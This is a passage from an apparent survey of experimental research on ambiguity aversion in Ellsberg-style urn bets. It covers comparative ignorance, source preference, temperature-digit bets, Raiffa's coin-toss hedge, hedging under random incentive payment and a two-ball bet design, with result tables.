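An earlier finding is harder to explain with maxmin. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject would rather bet on their own judgement than on a chance event they consider equally probable, and will even pay a premium to do so. In one of these experiments, described by Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, students who knew about football but not politics preferred betting on a football team to betting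 on an urn with the same chance of winning. If they gave the team a 70 per cent chance, for example, the urn had 70 winning chips out of 100. But they preferred the urn to a bet on an election result. Students who knew about politics but not football did the opposite. Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people can take credit for winning a bet on a subject they know, but feel foolish if they lose a bet on one they don't.

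### Side by side or alone

People who dislike betting on things they know little about may dislike it more when something reminds them of their ignorance. Fox and Tversky proposed that ambiguity aversion depends on comparing the unknown bet with a known one, and that it shrinks or disappears when a person considers the unknown bet alone. They called this the comparative ignorance hypothesis.

The test used 141 Stanford undergraduates and two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 50 red and 50 black chips and one with an unknown mix. Some students said how much they would pay for a bet on each bag, while others priced a bet on only one. The prize was a hypothetical 100 dollars. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) reports the average prices.

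| | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Same students priced both | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Different students priced each | $17.94 | $18.42 |

The gap of 9.49 dollars disappeared when different students priced the two bets. About two thirds of the change came from the known bet, which students valued more when they priced it alongside the unknown one. Fox and Tversky got similar results with real money.

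Later experiments have mostly found a weaker effect. In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001), Chow and Sarin also found a larger price gap when people priced both bets, but some of the gap remained when they priced only one. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support for the comparative ignorance hypothesis in markets. In *Explaining Attitudes Towards Ambiguity* (2002), Dolan and Jones had 93 people value bets with a 10-pound prize. Some saw a known and an ambiguous bet on the same screen, and others saw only one kind. The results did not support the hypothesis.

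Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large gap even when students priced one bet without comparing it to the other. They gave questionnaires to 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each began with a bet on either the known or the unknown bag, with a hypothetical prize of $55. In the two versions of the questionnaire, the average prices were $15.33 and $13.65 for the known bag, and $5.42 and $6.40 for the unknown one. But only black chips won, whereas Fox and Tversky's students had picked their own colour, so suspicion about the unknown bag's contents could account for some of the gap.

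Fox and Tversky had anticipated such results, writing that people who see only the unknown urn may think of a 50-50 urn themselves, especially if they already know the problem. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The evidence as a whole suggests that comparison widens the gap between the bets but is not its only cause. None of the formulas described so far allows for an effect of comparison, because in all of them a bet has the same value whatever else is on offer.

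### Events a person would swap

Chew and Sagi (2008), in *Small worlds*, provided a theory for people who have definite probabilities within each source but different attitudes to risk across sources. It rests on the idea of exchangeable events, which they had defined in an earlier working paper, *Event Exchangeability* (2004). Two events that can't both happen are exchangeable if the person never minds swapping their payoffs. For any payoffs x and y, and whatever she receives if neither event happens, she must be indifferent between

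x on the first event and y on the second

and

y on the first event and x on the second.

For red and black to be exchangeable in the unknown urn, a bettor must like 100 dollars on red and 20 on black exactly as much as 20 on red and 100 on black. Colour symmetry is the case where one payoff is zero. Chew and Sagi start from exchangeability. If red and black are exchangeable and are the only possible colours, each has a probability of one half.

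Chew and Sagi's example shows how the definition separates sources. An urn holds 50 numbered red balls and 50 balls that are green or blue in an unknown mix. Suppose a person dislikes the ambiguity and finds a bet on green only as good as a bet on 20 particular red balls. If green were exchangeable with those 20 balls, and blue with 20 other red balls, she could make both swaps without minding, and a bet on "green or blue" would be only as good to her as a bet on 40 red balls, although it wins on exactly 50 balls. Green and blue are therefore exchangeable with each other but not with these sets of red balls, even though she is indifferent between a bet on either colour and a bet on 20 red balls.

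Two events are comparable if one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other. Chew and Sagi call a self-contained collection of comparable events a small world. They prove that, under weak conditions, a person has a single probability for each event in a small world and is probabilistically sophisticated within it. Her attitude to risk can differ between small worlds. Ambiguity aversion then means being more averse to risk in the unknown urn's small world than in the known urn's.

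However, a maxmin person may be just as willing to swap the colours. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters need a source of uncertainty for which a wide range of probabilities would make no sense.

### A weighting function for each source

*The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) develops a version of source preference that experimenters can measure. In this version, as in Baillon and colleagues' model from the first section, a person follows rank-dependent utility but has a separate weighting function for each source.

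Suppose a person gives an even chance a weight of 0.45 when it comes from the known urn and 0.36 when it comes from the unknown urn, and her utility is the square root of the money she receives. For a prize of 100 dollars, a bet on either colour from the known urn has a utility of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, which is worth 20.25 dollars. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn has a utility of 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, which is worth 12.96 dollars. She shows the standard pattern, with indifference between the colours and an ambiguity premium of 7.29 dollars. Her caution about known chances lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.45, and her dislike of the unknown urn lowers it further to 0.36.

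In 1969 the economist Vernon Smith suggested using a different utility function for each urn instead. Someone with square-root utility for the known urn and cube-root utility for the unknown one would value the known bet at 25 dollars and the unknown bet at 12.50. To see whether utility or weights differ between urns, Abdellaoui and colleagues had 67 students value bets on two urns of eight balls. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours, while the unknown urn could hold several balls of some colours and none of others. The students' utility for money was nearly linear and almost the same for both urns, but their weights differed.

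| Winning colours | Median weight, known urn | Median weight, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The difference was statistically significant only when more than half of the colours won. For an even chance, it was much smaller than in the illustration above. The weights also rose more slowly for the unknown urn as the number of winning colours increased, so a person's dislike of that urn depends on how likely she is to win. A single measure of aversion would not show this.

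In a second experiment, 62 students bet on the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country. The researchers inferred probabilities from the students' choices rather than asking for them. They found the temperature at which a student was equally willing to bet on a higher or a lower reading, which gave each side a probability of one half, and then split each half in the same way. Students who could win real money gave significantly lower weights to the remote country's temperatures than to known chances at every probability tested. For Paris temperatures, the weights were significantly lower only when winning was likely. Students who made hypothetical choices showed no significant differences between sources.

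These results fit source preference, but a student may also have considered a wider range of probabilities for the foreign city than for Paris.

### The last digit of a temperature

Chew and colleagues removed most of the doubt about probabilities by using the last decimal digit of a temperature. A student bets on whether the highest temperature in a city on a past date, such as 31.4 degrees, ends in an odd or an even digit. Odd and even readings alternate every tenth of a degree, so a student whose guess could be several degrees off should consider neighbouring readings almost equally likely. Suppose she gives the most likely reading a 4 per cent chance and thinks readings become steadily less likely on either side. Her probabilities for odd and even then differ by at most 4 percentage points, so each lies between 48 and 52 per cent.

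This is true whether she expects a hot day or a cool one. A maxmin person may consider many distributions of temperature, but if they are all this smooth, odd and even are nearly equally likely under each of them. She should therefore value the bet almost as highly as one with a known even chance. The economist Mark Machina calls such events almost objective, because under any smooth distribution the chance gets closer to one half with each further decimal place.

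The main experiment used 2,066 students at the National University of Singapore. Each could win 60 Singapore dollars, about 43 US dollars, on each of eight bets, and the researchers paid for one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment. The benchmark bet was on a known deck of 10 red and 10 black cards. Five bets were on other decks of 20 red or black cards, and two were on the temperatures in Singapore and Istanbul. Students chose which colour to bet on, or odd or even for the temperatures, and then worked through lists of choices between each bet and sure sums from 15 to 35 Singapore dollars. The table compares each bet with the known deck.

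| Bet | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck with no information about the mix | 65.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Deck with 5 to 15 red cards | 55.8% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| Deck with 0 to 5 or 15 to 20 red cards | 53.6% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Compound: any number of red cards from 0 to 20, equally likely | 56.3% | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Compound: 5/8 chance of 16 red cards, otherwise none | 44.3% | 23.8% | 32.0% |
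| Singapore temperature, odd or even | 35.4% | 35.9% | 28.7% |
| Istanbul temperature, odd or even | 39.8% | 35.3% | 24.9% |

Students were only weakly averse to betting on temperatures. On average, they preferred a bet on the known deck to the sure sum in 5.2 rows of the list, compared with 5.0 for the Singapore temperature, 4.7 for the Istanbul temperature and 2.9 for the completely unknown deck. They still significantly preferred betting on Singapore to betting on Istanbul, although knowing the local climate hardly helps in guessing whether a digit is odd.

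Chew and colleagues then asked whether the same students disliked all three kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, compound risk and temperatures. For each student, they subtracted the value of each bet from the value of the known deck to get a premium. They then calculated how strongly the premiums were correlated, using Gillen and colleagues' method to correct for measurement error. They also repeated the experiment with 1,181 students in Beijing, using temperatures in Beijing and Tokyo.

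| Pair of premiums | Singapore, corrected | Beijing, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and compound risk | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ambiguity and temperature | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Compound risk and temperature | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In Singapore, 65.3 per cent of students were non-neutral towards all three kinds of uncertainty, and 5.7 per cent were neutral towards all three. Another 20.4 per cent were neutral only towards temperatures. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test showed much the same pattern, though the test could barely distinguish able students from very able ones because the median score was 57 out of 60.

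A further experiment with 208 students in Wuhan used bets on gains and losses at even and 10 per cent chances, plus bets with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The almost objective bets used the second decimal digit of the Tehran stock index. The average uncorrected correlations were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.59, in the order of the table.

These links are probably weaker than they look. The Singapore students valued the known deck only once, so an error in that value affects all of a student's premiums, and the correction can't remove this shared error. If a student's eight values differed only by independent errors of the same size, any two premiums would still have a correlation of 0.5. The uncorrected correlations between individual premiums in Singapore were mostly between 0.40 and 0.60. Such an error also inflates the 65.3 per cent, because one mistake in valuing the known deck can make a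 student look non-neutral towards everything. But a shared error hardly explains why ambiguity and compound risk had the closest link in both cities.

### Why no class of models gives all three links

Chew and colleagues compared their results with four classes of models. The table shows which attitudes each class allows and which of those attitudes it can link.

| Class of models | Ambiguity | Compound risk | Temperature digit | Possible link |
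|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several priors, such as maxmin | Non-neutral | Neutral | Neutral | None |
| Two stages, such as Segal's and the smooth model | Non-neutral | Non-neutral | Neutral | Ambiguity and compound risk |
| Sources in one stage, such as Chew and Sagi's | Non-neutral | Neutral | Non-neutral | Ambiguity and temperature |
| Sources in two stages | Non-neutral | Non-neutral | Neutral | Ambiguity and compound risk |

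Maxmin in its original setting explains only the aversion to ambiguity. It can't explain an aversion to compound lotteries, because it reduces them to simple ones. It also can't explain an aversion to the temperature bet, because all reasonable priors give the digit about the same chance. The two-stage models can explain the link that Halevy found, because a person may treat the unknown deck as a lottery over mixes. But they can't explain an aversion to the temperature bet either, for the same reason.

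Chew and Sagi's model allows a person to dislike temperatures as a source, but it reduces compound lotteries with known chances to simple ones, so it predicts that she values these lotteries the same as bets on the known deck. The models in the last row, which Robert Nau, Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul developed, allow only two sources. If these are the mix of cards and the draw, the temperature cannot be a third.

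A theorist could treat compound lotteries as one more source and drop the reduction assumption. The model would then allow all three aversions, but it wouldn't explain why aversions to ambiguity and compound risk are the most closely linked. Chew and colleagues therefore suggest a two-stage model in which people can also prefer some sources to others within a stage. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* suggests instead that people dislike bets that draw their attention to unpleasant unanswered questions. That explanation could apply to an unknown mix, a compound lottery or an unfamiliar city.

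The case against the models with several priors depends on students seeing that the digit is almost equally likely to be odd or even. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that some students may not think about narrow bands of temperature. A student who sees only two possibilities, odd and even, with no stated chances may find them as ambiguous as the colours in an unknown deck. Maxmin could then explain an aversion to betting on temperatures and its link with ambiguity aversion, and a two-stage model could explain all three links.

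### Can a separate function for each source fit anything?

An observer can choose the weights after seeing a person's choices, as with the set of priors in maxmin, and can make them fit whichever urn the person prefers. Ellsberg's four bets therefore don't test the model, and the observer can add another function for each new source. Fox and colleagues write that general source models are flexible enough to accommodate all their findings, but this flexibility also makes the models hard to refute.

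Within a single source, however, the model requires a person to give the same chance the same weight for every prize. If the person in the earlier illustration gives an even chance from the unknown urn a weight of 0.36, she should value a 400-dollar bet at (0.36 × 20)², or 51.84 dollars, and her matching probability should be the same as for 100 dollars. The person with variational preferences and the quadratic penalty breaks this rule.

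Abdellaoui and colleagues also tested the prediction that bets on equally likely events from the same source have equal value. In the unknown urn, bets on different colours had about the same value if they had the same number of winning colours. For the stock index and temperatures, the researchers found each student's midpoint for the whole range and then for its middle half. The two should coincide if the student's probabilities are consistent. The midpoints differed significantly in only one of six tests, for foreign temperatures with hypothetical payment. Each test used about 30 students, so it could have missed small differences.

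The model is also specific enough to fail some tests. A single weighting function can't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, so theorists have to treat the urn as a combination of two sources. Chew and Sagi's version wrongly predicts that people are neutral towards compound lotteries.

The model has no rule for predicting which sources people will dislike. Fox and colleagues propose that people dislike betting on facts that they don't know but someone could, and mind pure chance less. If so, people betting on an unknown urn of three balls should prefer to bet on the colour of one draw rather than on the majority colour, because luck can still help them in the draw. The experiments confirmed this for ambiguity-averse people. The smooth model predicts the same preference, since the mix alone decides whether a majority bet wins. But Fox and colleagues also found that they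 could change the appeal of an uncertain bet by describing it as more random or more knowable. To explain that, a weighting function would have to depend on how a person sees the source as well as on the source itself.

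## Tossing a coin to choose the colour: Raiffa's objection tested

Someone who dislikes the unknown urn may be able to remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on, as Howard Raiffa pointed out in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article. By January 1958, Raiffa had already asked members of a seminar whether they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with unknown numbers of each, and how much they would pay for each bet.

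Raiffa's suggestion is to toss a fair coin and bet on the unknown urn, naming red if the coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. If the ball is red, the person wins if the coin landed heads. If the ball is black, she wins if it landed tails. Either way, her chance is one half. With r red balls out of 100, it is

½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100 = ½,

whatever r is.

If half the balls in the known urn are red, tossing a coin to choose the colour makes a bet on the unknown urn exactly as good as a bet on the known one, so a person can accept Raiffa's argument and still take the known bet. The argument has more force when she gives up some chance of winning to bet on the known urn, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did when they preferred a known urn with only 49 winning balls. The coin gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning for every possible composition of the unknown urn, while the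 known bet gives her 49 per cent. By monotonicity, the rule that an option at least as good for every composition is at least as good overall, she should never prefer the known bet.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that most models of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin, the Choquet model, variational preferences and the smooth model, obey monotonicity. These models allow a person to choose the 49-ball bet if her only alternatives are to name red or black, but not if she is also offered the coin toss. Kuzmics (2017) had proved more generally that if a person can randomise and stick to the outcome, every choice these models allow is also consistent with subjective expected utility.

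Raiffa's argument doesn't refute the models. A maxmin person who considers chances of red from 0.3 to 0.7 values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 0.3, but values letting a coin choose the colour at 0.5, so she should prefer to toss the coin. But since coins are easy to find, it remains unclear why she would ever pay extra for the known urn.

### Coin first or draw first

The value of 0.5 comes from considering the ball first and the coin second. For either colour of ball, the coin gives her an even chance, so there is no worse case to worry about. But suppose she considers the coin first. After heads she holds a bet on red, which is worth 0.3 to her, and after tails a bet on black, which is also worth 0.3. The average is

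½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3,

so the coin gains her nothing, and she prefers the known urn with 49 winning balls.

Anscombe and Aumann assumed that a person doesn't care about the order. This assumption, now called reversal of order, makes the coin toss worth 0.5 either way.

A good argument supports this assumption if the urn is filled before the toss. The person who arrives at 0.3 uses a mostly black urn as her worst case after heads and a mostly red one after tails. The coin can't change the mix, so no single mix is bad for her after both heads and tails. But she will hold only one of the two bets when the ball comes out, and she knows no more about its chances than she did before the toss.

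Raiffa's version for Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the same conflict. He combined the bets people usually choose into one option, a bet on red after heads and on "black or yellow" after tails. The other option combines the bets they usually reject, black after heads and "red or yellow" after tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, each option has a one-half chance of winning, so someone who considers the ball first should be indifferent. Someone who considers the coin first should strictly prefer the first option, because it gives her the bet she prefers after both heads and tails.

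Ellsberg replied to Raiffa in his thesis that combining the bets with a coin created a different problem from the one he had posed, so people's answers to it did not bear on the original choices. If the two problems were to count as the same, he found nothing compelling in the preferences that Raiffa considered compelling. The first reply is right that the person in Ellsberg's problem isn't offered a coin, but it doesn't explain why she shouldn't toss one herself.

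She may be unable to stick to the coin's answer. After the coin lands heads, she can still change her mind, and a maxmin person will want to, because she has a bet worth 0.3 and could have one worth 0.49. If she tosses again, she will face the same problem. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a formal version of this objection by the economist Sophie Bade, who assumes that a person doesn't revise her beliefs after a signal unrelated to her situation, such as an independent coin toss. Kuzmics and colleagues add simpler explanations. She may not think of tossing a coin, she may not follow the argument, or she may have no coin and doubt that she can imagine a fair toss.

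### Models in which the order matters

Kyoungwon Seo in 2009 and Kota Saito in 2015 developed models without the reversal-of-order assumption, so a person in them may value a coin toss before the draw differently from one after it. Kuzmics and colleagues note that such models are not monotone, so she can choose the 49-ball bet over a coin toss that is better for every mix.

Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's 2020 model, which *Randomize at your own Risk* explains with a small bag of chips, also takes account of when someone fills the urn. A person considers several scenarios, each a set of priors. For each scenario, she finds the lowest value of the bet she would hold after heads and the lowest value of the bet she would hold after tails, and averages the two. She values the coin toss at the lowest of these averages.

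Suppose the unknown bag holds two chips, each red or black, and winning is worth 1. If someone filled the bag before the toss, each possible mix is a separate scenario.

| Red chips in the bag | Value after heads (bet on red) | Value after tails (bet on black) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

If somebody fills the bag before the toss, the coin toss is worth ½, as Raiffa claimed. If somebody fills it after the toss, any of the three mixes can follow either result. The worst mix is two black chips after heads, when the bet is on red, and two red chips after tails, when the bet is on black. The coin toss is then worth 0, as if an opponent could see the coin before filling the bag. Saito's model makes the same distinction. In most experiments the unknown urn is filled before anyone makes a choice, so on this account a mental coin toss could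 work as Raiffa claimed.

### Showing people the argument

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument once they have heard it. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, they showed students a known box with 49 white and 51 red balls and an unknown box with 100 balls, each green or yellow. Each student bet once, for a $10 prize, either on white from the known box or on a colour of their choice from the unknown box. Whatever probability a student gave to green, either green or yellow would have at least a 50% chance of winning, so no single probability for green can explain a choice of white, which had a 49% chance.

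In some sessions, the students could also let a coin toss decide between green and yellow. A fellow student tossed the coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters then placed the bet, so nobody could change the colour after the toss. Taking the known box in these sessions violates monotonicity.

Some students first watched short videos. One started with the ball and explained that a colour chosen by coin toss wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The other started with the coin and explained that nobody can state the chance of winning after heads or after tails. Both ended with a reminder that white had a 49 per cent chance of winning, and neither recommended a choice. In sessions without the coin option, another video suggested imagining a coin toss. The table shows the choices of the 364 students.

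| Videos | Chose the known box, no coin option | Chose the known box, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Ball first | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Coin first | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, offering the coin made little difference to the share of students who chose the known box. Most students evidently don't find Raiffa's argument on their own. When the coin was on offer, the ball-first video raised the share who chose the coin from 26 to 67 per cent. The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many students had not fully understood their options from the usual description. Some may have taken a one-sided video as a hint, so the researchers also made the opposing one.

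The choices after both videos are the best evidence of what people think on reflection. When the students had no coin option, 58 per cent chose the known box, and when they had one, only 23 per cent did. Monotone models of ambiguity aversion predict this difference. It is highly significant, but the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. Neither the rise from 45 to 58 per cent without the coin option nor the fall from 37 to 23 per cent with it is significant on its own at the usual 5 per cent level.

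Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that at most 35 per cent of students (58 minus 23) fit models of ambiguity aversion but not subjective expected utility. The 23 per cent who chose the known box despite the coin fit none of the monotone models. They don't fit Seo's, Saito's or Ke and Zhang's models either, because the toss came after the draw. Suspicion about the unknown box's contents can't explain their choice, since no mix of colours lowers the coin's chance of winning, but confusion may partly explain it.

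Students without a real coin option did not give up the known box after hearing both sides, although Harry Roberts had expected people in their position to do so. After watching the videos, however, 17 per cent of them said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3 per cent of students with the coin option.

### Do ambiguity-averse people like coin tosses?

If ambiguity-averse people follow maxmin or a similar model in Anscombe and Aumann's setting, they should value a bet more when a coin toss determines its colour. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this in Heidelberg (*Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, 2009) with two urns, one known and one unknown, each holding 20 white or yellow balls. Subjects valued a ticket on each colour from each urn. They also valued a "chameleon ticket", which became a yellow ticket on the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a white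 one if it landed tails. To prevent suspicion, one of the subjects supplied the coin.

*Randomize at your own Risk* classified subjects as liking randomisation if they valued the chameleon ticket above both single-colour tickets on the unknown urn. It found no link between liking randomisation and ambiguity aversion. Only 6 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked randomisation. Ambiguity-averse subjects who treated the colours alike were more likely to be neutral towards the coin than to like it, and some seemed to dislike it.

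We would expect people to be indifferent to the coin if they consider each colour after the toss. Indifference also fits a version of the Choquet model in which each uncertain state includes both the coin toss and the ball drawn. This version has four states, such as "heads and red", and the chameleon ticket wins in two of them. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed in 1996 that a person with convex weights in this version gains nothing from randomising. The result is therefore evidence against a taste for coin tosses more than against ambiguity aversion.

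The payment method complicates the result. Dominiak and Schnedler paid subjects for every decision, with a separate draw for each ticket, to avoid adding another random device. But someone who holds both a white and a yellow ticket on the unknown urn is already protected against an unfavourable mix, because the two colours can't both be scarce. *Randomize at your own Risk* criticises the experiment for allowing this protection and for using stakes of only 0.10 euros.

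Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, gave each subject one combined decision. A bag held 24 marbles, blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Subjects named one colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and one if it landed tails, for a prize of 5 euros. Anyone who named a different colour for each side had an even chance of winning whatever the mix, while anyone who named the same colour twice was betting on that colour.

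Only about a third of subjects named different colours when the draw came before the toss. If half of them had been ambiguity averse and had understood the bets, at least half should have named different colours. The layout of the form may have lowered the share. The form always listed blue first, and subjects named blue twice much more often than yellow twice, as people who didn't care which they chose might do.

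The researchers also changed the order of events. In a second treatment the coin landed before the draw, and in a third someone tossed it under a cup before subjects made their decisions. With about 60 people in each treatment, they found no significant difference in how many hedged. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), also reports that reversal of order seems to hold and that few people hedge. However, because so few people used the coin in any order, the experiment provides little evidence about how those who do use it would respond to the order.

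### The experimenter's coin

Many experiments already include a coin toss like the one Raiffa proposed. Suppose a subject chooses between the known and unknown urns for a bet on red, and then again for a bet on black. Under the random incentive system, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which of the two choices to pay for. A subject who chooses the unknown urn both times therefore has an even chance of winning, whichever ball is drawn. The experimenter enforces the result of the toss, so she doesn't need the willpower that Raiffa's plan requires. Paying for both choices on the same draw would be worse, because the two bets on the unknown urn would together guarantee her exactly one prize.

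Whether this matters depends on how she thinks about the experiment. If she considers each choice separately, she will take the known urn both times and reveal her aversion. If she considers the experiment as a whole, she may take the unknown urn both times and appear neutral.

*Randomize at your own Risk* reports an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li that measured the effect. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held two chips that could each be red or blue. A winning bet paid 10 euros on the known bag and 10.20 euros on the unknown bag, to rule out indifference.

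In the Single treatment, subjects picked a colour and chose one bag for it. In the other treatments, they chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll decided which choice counted. The roll came after the draw in the After treatment. In the Before treatment, it came before subjects chose, and each subject held the result in a sealed envelope while choosing. The last column shows how many subjects took the known bag every time.

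| Treatment | Order of events | Subjects | Always the known bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | choice, draw | 84 | 50.0% |
| Before | die, choices, draw | 87 | 28.7% |
| After | choices, draw, die | 87 | 25.3% |

Two further treatments with six choices gave similar results. Because the rate fell from 50 per cent to about half that level, the researchers estimate that half of ambiguity-averse subjects treat their choices as one problem. These subjects used the die as a hedge.

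The envelopes should have helped subjects consider each choice separately. A subject who thinks "if my envelope says red, I want the known bag, and if it says blue, I want the known bag" will choose it both times. The researchers therefore expected more aversion in the Before treatment than in the After treatment, and were surprised to find no significant difference. The subjects who hedged seem to have treated the two orders as equivalent.

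Random answers would also have produced 50 per cent in the Single treatment and 25 per cent in the others, but they should have made all four combinations of answers equally common. In the After treatment, 35 of the 87 subjects chose the unknown bag both times, while only 6 chose it for red and the known bag for blue. If careless subjects chose each combination equally often, they can account for only about 7 of the 25 percentage points by which aversion fell.

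A follow-up study in 2020 varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. If people mentally tossed a coin and thought about the bag as Saito or Ke and Zhang suggest, fewer should have taken the known bag when the unknown one was already full. The researchers found no sign of this. These models also predict that the random incentive system offers no hedge if the choice that counts is selected before the experimenter fills the bag. In that case, the share of people who always took the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower than in the single-choice treatments. This difference is weak evidence against the models, because it was not significant at the 5 per cent level and the pandemic cut the study short at 215 subjects.

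The findings are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which few people hedged with a coin even though they were plainly offered one. The extra 20 cents paid by the unknown bag may explain the difference, because it gave people who saw the hedge a reason to use it, whereas in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment the hedge paid no more than a bet on one colour. Putting the questions for both colours on one sheet may also have encouraged hedging, because subjects could balance one choice against the other without thinking of it as randomising.

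### What this means for the replications

Experiments that use the random incentive system, which pays for one randomly selected choice out of several, may underestimate how many people prefer the known urn. In the six-choice treatments, most people who did not show strict ambiguity aversion appeared neutral or only weakly averse. The system therefore seems to make averse people look neutral, but not ambiguity-seeking.

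Raiffa's hedge needs bets on both colours from the same unknown urn, so how much it affects a study depends on the bets offered. Dimmock and colleagues made purple the winning colour in all their even-chance questions. Kocher and colleagues' subjects bet on the same colour throughout the list, so even choosing the unknown urn in every row didn't provide this hedge. Halevy's subjects made only one bet on the unknown urn. Binmore and colleagues' subjects, by contrast, chose repeatedly between bets that included black and "red or white", which together cover every card. Some of them may have balanced these bets against each other, which could be one reason the experiment found so little aversion.

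Doubling the share of averse people in every experiment of this kind would be wrong, because Baillon, Halevy and Li deliberately made the hedge easy to see. They don't know how many people would notice it among dozens of questions spread over several pages.

Experimenters can avoid the hedge by asking each subject for a single bet, on whichever colour they like, with a small bonus on the unknown urn. But this design can't show which of the subjects who choose the unknown urn like ambiguity. To find out, experimenters have to either ask about the other colour too, which brings back the hedge, or assume that subjects consider the colours equally likely.

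## Betting on two draws: avoiding the unknown urn when it cannot hurt

Raiffa's coin toss helps only people who think of it. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus tested a bet that is at least as good on the unknown urn as on the known urn, whatever the mix of colours, so people don't need a coin toss to protect themselves. Jabarian had described the idea in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020).

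The person picks one of the two urns. Someone draws a ball from it, puts the ball back and draws again, and she wins if the two balls have the same colour. If the share of red balls is p, both balls are red with probability p² and both are black with probability (1 − p)². Her chance of winning is therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The last term can't be negative, so the chance is lowest, at exactly one half, when an urn holds an even mix, as the known urn does. It is 0.52 for an urn with 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, and 1 for an urn with only one colour.

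The bet names no colour, so a person who believes that red is scarce in the unknown urn has a reason to like the bet. Suspicion of the experimenter isn't a reason to avoid that urn either, because the worst mix of colours a hostile experimenter could choose is the same as the known urn's.

### What the models predict

For each bet on the unknown urn, the table shows the known chance of winning that is equally good. The two-ball bet on the known urn is equivalent to a 0.50 chance in every row.

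| Model | Assumption about the unknown urn | One-ball bet | Two-ball bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | every mix equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Maxmin | every mix possible | 0 | 0.50 |
| α-maxmin | every mix possible, weight 0.52 on the worst | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Smooth, square-root φ | 20 or 80 red balls, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The maxmin person judges the unknown urn by its worst mix, which is now the even one, so she is indifferent between the urns. In the smooth model, a person with a spread-out second-order prior prefers the unknown urn, because every uneven mix raises her chance of winning. In the table's example, the chance is 0.68 with either 20 or 80 red balls, so it doesn't matter to her which it is. None of these people can strictly prefer the known urn, because their preferences all obey monotonicity.

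The predictions assume that she thinks both balls come from the same mix and that the first draw doesn't affect the second. Savage's axioms don't require either belief. As Jabarian and Lazarus point out, someone who believed that two balls from the unknown urn always have different colours could avoid that urn without breaking any of the axioms, though she would be ignoring what the experimenters had told her.

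### What people paid

Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 Americans, representative of the country by age and gender, through the survey platform Prolific. They used price lists in steps of 10 cents to find each person's certainty equivalents for bets with a 3-dollar prize, and asked about the main bets twice. Anyone who failed a three-question quiz on the instructions had to leave. The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check or gave two values for the same bet that were more than a dollar apart, which left 708.

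| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 50% | 118.1 cents |
| Two balls, known urn | 50% | 109.6 cents |
| Two balls, unknown urn | at least 50% | 101.0 cents |

About 45 per cent of people valued the two-ball bet more on the known urn than on the unknown one. On average, they valued it 8.5 per cent more. The paper's headline figure of 55 per cent comes from comparing the one-ball bet on the known urn with the two-ball bet on the unknown urn, so it also includes people who simply disliked the second draw.

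The average difference is better evidence of a preference for the known urn than the 45 per cent is. If everyone were indifferent, as maxmin allows, but made small errors, nearly half would still value the known urn more. Those errors would cancel out on average, however, and the average difference of 8.6 cents is much too large to be chance. So some people do prefer the known urn, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

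Yang and Yao's (2017) *Testing ambiguity theories with a mean-preserving design* had already used two draws from one urn, but with a different winning colour for each. A subject won 50 yuan if the first ball was red and another 50 if the second was white. The average payout is 50 yuan for every mix, and only the risk varies. An urn with a single colour pays exactly 50 yuan, while an even mix gives a one-in-four chance of nothing and a one-in-four chance of 100 yuan. Risk-averse people should therefore prefer the unknown urn, and risk-seeking people the known one.

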